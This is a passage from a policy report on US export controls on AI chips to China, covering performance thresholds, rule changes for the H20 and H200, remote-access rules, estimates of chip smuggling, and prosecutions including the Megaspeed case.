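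Export controls have not clearly kept Chinese models far from the frontier. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was only 64 days old, although distillation may have helped. DeepSeek also kept making its models more efficient. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* that V4.1 Flash needed only a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory and an eighth as much storage, though it still made things up during long tasks. Liang Wenfeng has told investors that training on more Chinese chips is a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Brookings had warned that efficient methods would become more valuable if China solved its hardware problem.

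### From one training run to all the chips

If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had about 20,000 H800s and H100s, the V3 training run used about a tenth of them. Halving that stock would not have prevented the run, but it would have left far fewer chips for running experiments, generating synthetic data and serving customers.

Heim and Huang therefore argued that export controls are better at constraining a whole AI industry than at stopping a single training run. Heim explained in the interview how a chip shortage can make itself worse. A company with fewer chips serves fewer users, so it earns less money and collects less data, and then has less to spend on chips for its next model. Chips also limit how many AI agents a company can run on research at once. If two companies have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many agents.

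On this view, compute governance should target the total computing power available to a company or country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, published a week before R1, came close to this idea. It would have capped chip exports to many countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. The thresholds in force in the EU and California do not account for a company's total capacity.

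Total capacity is hard to define. Counting only operations per second would greatly understate the H20's usefulness for inference, so a good measure also has to include memory. A fixed cap would allow more capability over time, much as a fixed training threshold does, because better methods let the same chips do more. This is less of a problem when a government cares about its lead over a rival, since both sides can use many of the same improvements.

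Governments would also need to know where the chips are. Ord points out that companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than a large training run, so governments would learn less from watching the biggest data centres. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread out than pre-training, because the machines need to exchange weight updates less often.

Even a perfect count would not answer Toner's objection that limits on chips do little against small-scale misuse. Heim and Huang agreed that the effect of such limits depends on how much inference a use needs. A shortage of chips could make mass surveillance much harder but would have less effect on uses that serve one person.

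## Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

American export controls come closer than any other government policy to capping another country's total computing capacity. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, decides whether to grant one. It nearly always refuses applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial" but may approve those reviewed "case-by-case". Since 2022 the bureau has repeatedly changed which chips need a licence and how it measures them.

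### Where the supply chain is narrow

An AI chip begins as a design, which a factory prints onto silicon with light. Another plant packages the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights while the chip works. A manufacturer builds the packaged chips into servers, and a cloud company may rent those servers out.

| Stage | Main companies | Effect of a control there |
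|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD; Huawei in China | Stops sales of the best finished chips immediately |
| Lithography (printing circuits) | ASML; Nikon for older machines | Makes advanced chips slower and costlier to produce in China |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China | Stops Chinese designers from having chips made abroad |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Limits how many AI chips China can finish, even if it can print the processors |
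| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Gives officials another place to check what a chip is and who ordered it |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn and many others | Depends on each seller knowing its customers |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | Reaches companies that rent chips instead of buying them |

Lithography is the stage of chipmaking with the fewest suppliers. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines print with light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines, and the Dutch government has never let the company export one to China. Chinese factories can print fine circuits with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, as SMIC did for a Huawei phone chip in 2023, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of ruining the chip.

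A ban on chip sales affects the buying country within months, though it can keep using the chips it already owns. A ban on chipmaking machines works more slowly. It hardly changes that year's supply of chips, but the country's factories may produce fewer and worse chips for a decade.

ASML and TSMC are foreign companies, so the United States needs a legal basis to restrict their sales. It relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools. The United States still prefers its allies to pass their own rules, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023.

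### What the rules measured

The first broad controls, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They also restricted what American citizens and companies could do to help Chinese chip factories. To decide which chips counted as advanced, officials used a measure now called total processing performance, or TPP:

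TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Including the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring twice as high just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, which was above the limit of 4,800.

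A chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That condition made sense if the goal was to limit large training clusters, which depend on fast connections between chips. But it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H800, which had three times the A100's TPP but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about connections and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips that were each below the TPP limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370, below the nearest limit of 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, below the nearest limit of 3.2.

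| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | About 2,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | Licence needed since October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | 4,000 | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case since January 2026 |
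| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

TPP takes no account of memory speed, which is the H20's main strength for inference.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more types of chipmaking equipment. It also extended American jurisdiction over some foreign-made equipment to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips.

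Chinese designers could still try to have chips made abroad by hiding their identity, and in 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made component inside a Huawei AI processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires factories and packaging companies to treat an advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example if the government has approved its designer. This puts the burden of proof on the few companies able to make such chips. The process has been slow, and in April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval.

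### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last week, the Biden administration introduced the AI Diffusion Framework to try to control where AI chips went. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) described the framework as a set of worldwide licensing requirements, most of which were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. The framework also covered the weights of some closed models.

The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained under a presumption of denial. Most countries were in between. Each could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million (about 50,000 H100s) by the end of 2027, unless the buyers qualified for special treatment. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer, did not count towards the cap.

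The framework also restricted many countries that were not US adversaries. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

It offered no full replacement for eighteen months, and the withdrawal may have opened a gap, because companies could no longer be sure that they needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department responded in May 2026 by announcing that it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nobody knew how many chips such subsidiaries had bought in the meantime, and the department did not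 make them stop using those chips.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

Policy on individual chips changed direction more often. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. The government imposed this requirement by letter, so it published no rule in the Federal Register. By July the administration had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

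In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, making chips eligible for case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X and well below those of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

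An exporter also has to certify that:

- Chinese buyers will receive no more than half as many units of the product as American customers have
- the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment

The 50% limit is unusual because it depends on American purchases instead of a fixed number of operations. The bureau said it wanted to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. Because this goal is relative, better algorithms do not make the limit obsolete. But the limit applies to each product separately, so it does not cap China's total.

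The sales were slow to begin. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in late August. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. By then Beijing was restricting imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, and several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

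Those 600,000 chips would have provided more than a third of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese government was therefore keeping out a large amount of computing power that the US government had been prepared to let companies sell.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip abroad. The bureau had decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve customers in Beijing without a licence, though it would have needed one to send them the hardware.

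The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on these customers after it has the chips. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

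"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 chips

That is tiny compared with a frontier cluster, but not compared with what efficient developers need. A company with 760 H800s, which have the same TPP, could repeat the 2.788 million chip-hours of DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months. If the compute needed for the same performance fell threefold in a year, the company could train an equally good model a year later in less than two months. A fixed limit on rented capacity therefore lets a company train more capable models every year, provided it knows the newer methods.

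The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting a smaller amount from each of several unconnected providers. This would be awkward for one large training run but practical for inference. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the limit and the method of adding up sites during the public comment period, which runs until January.

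The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media feeds. These systems need a lot of computing power, but the bureau does not regard them as the same kind of threat. However, the same chips can train a language model, so a data centre has to know what its customer is doing with them.

The bureau also added a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The bureau also gave factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip is not controlled, and it formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Framework from the regulations.

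Cheaper training does not seem to have prompted any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to cloud computing, which had made it easier to get round controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule came out as Congress was preparing to question the administration about chips reaching China. On 3 December, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on that subject (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The growing importance of inference had more influence on the content of the rules. The bureau's explanation of the November rule mentions running advanced models as well as training them, and the January limits include memory speed.

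### How large is China's compute gap?

The best recent evidence that China is short of compute comes from one data centre, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that it had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the difference comes from the chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy.

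Comparing the largest sites does not show how much computing power each country has in total, since Chinese companies may spread their chips among more buildings and also rent capacity abroad. But location alone does not easily explain a fourteenfold difference, and the largest sites matter for frontier training.

Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. These two facts are compatible, because the whole frontier is moving so quickly. If a follower always has a fixed fraction of the leader's compute and equally good methods, then

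lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(g)

where g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. If training runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g is 15, and a fourteenfold disadvantage in compute produces a lag of about 12 months. If algorithms improve tenfold instead, g is 50 and the lag is about 8 months.

This calculation is rough because it treats the ratio between two buildings as the ratio between two countries' training runs, and it leaves out distillation, which would shorten the lag. The result still falls within the 6 to 18 months that DeepSeek's founder gave for China's distance behind the United States. By this estimate, a large hardware disadvantage should delay the best available model by about a year and cause a shortage of chips for serving customers, so a small lag is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

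Huawei's output is uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 production, which would imply about 300,000 in 2025. Even the 2026 plan only equals the number of H200s held in Hong Kong, and the H200 is faster than the 910C.

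The quality of Chinese chips is improving, though from a low base. When Huawei announced its Ascend 950 series in September 2025, it promised a quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. More strikingly, Huawei said it would supply its own high-bandwidth memory, less than a year after the United States restricted foreign supplies.

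DeepSeek's experience suggests that Chinese chips became useful for inference sooner than for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia chips for training. By December 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's work to reduce the model's memory needs may have partly compensated for the chips' limitations.

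Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen much further than the gap in quality between its chips and Chinese ones would suggest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at 95% before the controls, 50% in May 2025 and zero by that October. The US and Chinese governments both contributed to the fall, so it does not measure how good Chinese chips had become.

### The case against the controls, and the reply

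Huang is the most prominent critic. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he accepts some limits for national security but thinks a complete ban would push China to build its own chip industry, which would have a protected market at home and could later compete with American companies abroad. If Chinese developers used Nvidia's chips, they would remain dependent on American technology. Nvidia would gain from these sales, and Huang has put the value of China's AI market at $50 billion.

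The argument is strongest for software. Developers write programs for a particular maker's chips, and moving them to another maker's is slow and expensive. Once DeepSeek has adapted its models to Huawei's chips and published the code, other companies can make the same move more cheaply, and that work would not be undone if the United States later resumed sales.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to replace American chips regardless. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. Its refusal to admit most of the H200s in 2026 weakens Huang's argument, since a government that turns away chips its companies want will not let them become dependent on American chips.

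They can also argue that production limits Huawei's sales more than demand does. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an imported H200 adds to China's total computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. This argument is plausible as long as Chinese companies face shortages, but it weakens as domestic output grows, because imports would then compete with Huawei for buyers.

Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are easier to defend than controls on finished chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends more customers to Huawei, which can supply fewer of them if lithography machines are also banned. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead. Equipment controls also encourage China to develop substitutes, but more slowly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built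 a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Losing sales in China has hurt Nvidia less than its complaints suggest. The H20 decision of April 2025 led to a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. But in the quarter when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products, those sales made up only about 2% of its data-centre revenue, which had more than doubled in a year to $107.6 billion. While memory and factory capacity are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of its chips to customers outside China. The Chinese market would be much more valuable to it if there were a glut.

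The critics' complaint about unclear aims is harder to answer. In January 2026 the bureau justified H200 sales as a way to support American leadership in AI. In November it justified the remote-access rule by citing the danger that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. An H200 is as useful for those purposes in Shanghai as in Kuala Lumpur. Yet under the January rule the bureau could consider a Chinese company's application for its Shanghai data centre on its merits, while an application to put the same chip in the company's Malaysian data centre faced a presumption of denial. Taking a quarter of the proceeds does not make a dangerous sale safer, and it is unclear why a sale that is not dangerous should need a licence.

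Some of this inconsistency is reasonable. A government may want to keep China behind without cutting it off completely, and it may trade some access for something else in negotiations, as Trump did after meeting Xi Jinping. But a policy with several changing aims is hard to evaluate. The controls may be working if the aim is a lead of about a year at the frontier, but they have already failed if the aim is to keep China from having any model that can help with a cyberattack.

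### Why the controls reach a rival state but not a small group

A state competing at the frontier needs many chips at once. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, which would keep about 160,000 H100s busy for three months at 40% of their rated speed. A country with only half as many chips would need six months or have to settle for a smaller training run. Export controls can therefore slow a rival even if some chips get through.

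A small group that wants to misuse an existing model needs very few chips. Two eight-chip H200 servers have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, whose compressed weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. Their combined TPP is about 250,000, so a data centre could rent out nearly fifty such pairs to Chinese customers before reaching the limit in the November rule. The limit does not apply to groups based in countries that are not under an arms embargo.

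Smaller models are even harder to control through export rules because they can run on gaming cards. The October 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card. Nvidia responded with a version for China that had about a tenth fewer processing cores but the same amount of memory, which determines how large a model will fit. To stop people from running dangerous models on such cards, a government would have to restrict ordinary consumer electronics in every country, including its own.

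The controls may still affect small groups indirectly, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. If a chip shortage delays Moonshot or DeepSeek by several months, everyone who relies on their models has to wait too, but only until another developer publishes something comparable. Amazon's Ergo was only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so even if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing, people would not have waited much more than three months for a model of similar ability.

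## Chip smuggling: estimates and enforcement

Chip controls hold a rival back only if they keep most of the chips from it, so once American policy depended on these controls, researchers needed to know how many chips were being smuggled. In 2023, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, by Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described smuggling as limited but said it could grow, because Chinese demand was rising while the United States was cutting off the best chips. In a paper that year for the research institute CNAS, Grunewald and Tim Fist also expected the trade to grow. It did, and by April 2026 the central estimate was that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, about as much computing power as xAI had at the end of 2025.

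### From reported cases to a total

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including single orders worth $120 million and $103 million. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Based on the stock that some sellers claimed, these listings implied about 100,000 H100s, although sellers can exaggerate.

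The researchers estimated a total from these fragments by simulating two general smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China. In the other, a working cloud company buys much larger quantities and passes some of them on. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they order, so the researchers ran the simulation with many plausible values for each unknown. In the median estimate, smuggled chips provided 10% of the training compute and 6% of the inference compute that China acquired in 2024. At the top of the range, the shares were 40% and 30%.

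Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measured the smuggling trade by looking at chips that went missing from legal supply chains abroad and at chips on sale in China. Reselling controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers there have little reason to hide.

For the missing chips, Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and news investigations. They came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Servers made by the American company Supermicro accounted for 141,000 of these, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for another 111,000. Some of this hardware may never have reached China, while other smuggling went unnoticed, so the calculation is roughly

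smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share detected

Epoch AI assumed that at least half of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anything from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Taking the middle of both ranges leaves about 190,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also assumed that reports of smuggling were about 80% accurate and that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of the trade:

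190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full simulation gave a median of 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess that Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. With a detection rate of 80%, the same calculation would give 190,000, and with a rate of 10%, 1.5 million.

To estimate how many smuggled chips were sold in China, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI then raised the total to allow for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI averaged the two simulations to get its estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000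 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI compared its estimates with those of CNAS and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives each estimate in H100 equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Not estimated | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

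Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumed the smuggled chips were newer and faster. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed several of the CNAS assumptions about dealers. If dealers sell far fewer chips than the press reports suggest, all three estimates are too high.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the value per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, or fewer if the importers paid black-market prices. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries sometimes record the same goods differently for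 innocent reasons, but its size is consistent with the larger estimates.

Public documents that name specific chips show much less smuggling than the large estimates. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments over three years, worth a total of $13.4 million. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the trade, but the gap also shows how much the large estimates depend on assumptions about unobserved smuggling.

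### How smuggling compares with China's other supplies

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100 equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. At the central estimate, smuggled chips therefore made up about a third of the country's total AI compute. They provided three times as much compute as all the H20s China legally imported before the United States restricted them. If the smuggled chips had all been in suitable clusters, they could have supported four simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

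Smugglers supplied about a fifth of the total compute at the low end of the range, and more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined at the high end. These comparisons count only arithmetic speed, so they understate the H20's value for inference.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Most of that comes from domestic companies and foreign cloud services. By this count, smuggling provided closer to a quarter of China's compute.

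Stricter controls also encourage smuggling because they make each smuggled chip more valuable. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of controlled chips in the months after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20. Stricter controls therefore need stricter enforcement to have their full effect.

### The prosecutions

According to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement in November 2026 that six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration had led to charges against 17 people. They also said that fines for export violations had reached 18 times their level under President Biden. The table lists the main American cases and one from Taiwan.

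| Case | What prosecutors allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported and another 50 H200s stopped | The oldest of these cases, from November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | Plea deal |
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary, at least $510 million of which went to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
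| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers sent to China | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Nvidia and Supermicro staff, Taiwan | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips sold illegally, 74 of which entered China | Nine people charged in August 2026 |

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the American cases. A company with a plausible name buys the hardware, false documents conceal the real customer, and the goods pass through another country. Some of the front companies were unconvincing. Janford had a property company's name but had never completed a property deal, and a US attorney said that Hao Global had almost no assets.

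In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official also alleged that Earthmade's owner had sold American AI hardware to the Chinese government. If so, at least some smuggled chips reached the buyer the US government most wanted to keep them from.

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese case called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro is a defendant in the American case over Supermicro servers.

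### Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew

Megaspeed is the second-largest case on Epoch AI's list, after the Supermicro servers, but the evidence is weaker than in the indictments. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or in data centres that Nvidia did not visit.

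The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. No one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

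The reason for the handover is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said that senior department officials had agreed to this. 黃 reports that Commerce officials denied that anyone senior had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case.

Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the first week of December. He had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that he no longer denied that chips were smuggled but refused to say whether he stood by his earlier remark. It also reports that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling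 to the company.

Two days later, Jensen Huang explained to the Senate that inspectors had got the impression Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some of the boxes, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He said he regretted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The senators also asked about his personal relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and he denied giving her confidential information.

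Nvidia says it has complied with the law. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He also argued that no company could stop smuggling on its own because the supply chain is too complex. Nvidia has created two senior posts, one for compliance and one for intelligence, and a board committee to oversee export controls.

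This defence depends on what Nvidia believed, so it matters how hard the company tried to find out about violations. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that fifteen national security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had deliberately avoided learning about them. It also quotes a source who said that Nvidia was not the target of any existing national security investigation. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator wants the letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told the company.

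### Money, inspections and informants

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, is small compared with the trade it polices. In June 2025 CNAS put the bureau's annual budget at $191 million, of which about $55 million was spent on enforcement. Smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The White House had requested $313 million for the bureau for 2026, and CNAS wanted Congress to approve it. CNAS expected penalties to cover the spending, since several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

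A simple calculation shows why detection matters as much as the size of the fine. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If the authorities caught a quarter of all sales and collected the full fine each time, smugglers would pay on average

0.25 × 2 = 0.5

times the value of their goods. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the markup would cover the fines. At a detection rate of 50%, the average fine would equal the full value of the goods and cancel even the highest markup. Smugglers also have to pay brokers and risk up to 20 years in prison, but many live in countries where American prosecutors can't easily reach them or their money.

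Sellers could stop some of these deals before any chips move. CNAS wanted chip companies to investigate buyers more thoroughly, require their distributors to do the same, and tell the government what they had done. Checking whether a company that orders millions of dollars of servers has an office, staff and a data centre would have raised questions about Janford or Hao Global. Such checks would be less effective against a real cloud company that uses most of its chips and diverts the rest.

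For such buyers, officials rely on end-use checks, in which an inspector visits the site and confirms that the hardware is there. These checks can fail. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that the 2,107 servers auditors counted in August 2025 were dummies, and that the real ones had already gone to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that people involved in the scheme allegedly swapped serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection that December. Counting machines and reading their labels may therefore reveal little about whether the real hardware is there.

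People inside a smuggling operation know much more about it than outsiders do, so CNAS recommended paying them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has had such a programme since 2011. It has awarded informants over $2.2 billion. Since they receive 10% to 30% of the penalty, this implies that their tips helped it collect at least $7 billion. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a similar scheme for export controls in April 2025. CNAS also suggested letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty. Rewards can attract false or self-interested claims that investigators would have to sort through, but the government pays only when a case succeeds.

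Another proposal would make exporters and owners notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip leaves the country or changes hands. Officials now often have to reconstruct a chip's history after it has disappeared. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A record of each transfer would show officials where to look, although it would depend on owners telling the truth.

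### Making chips prove where they are

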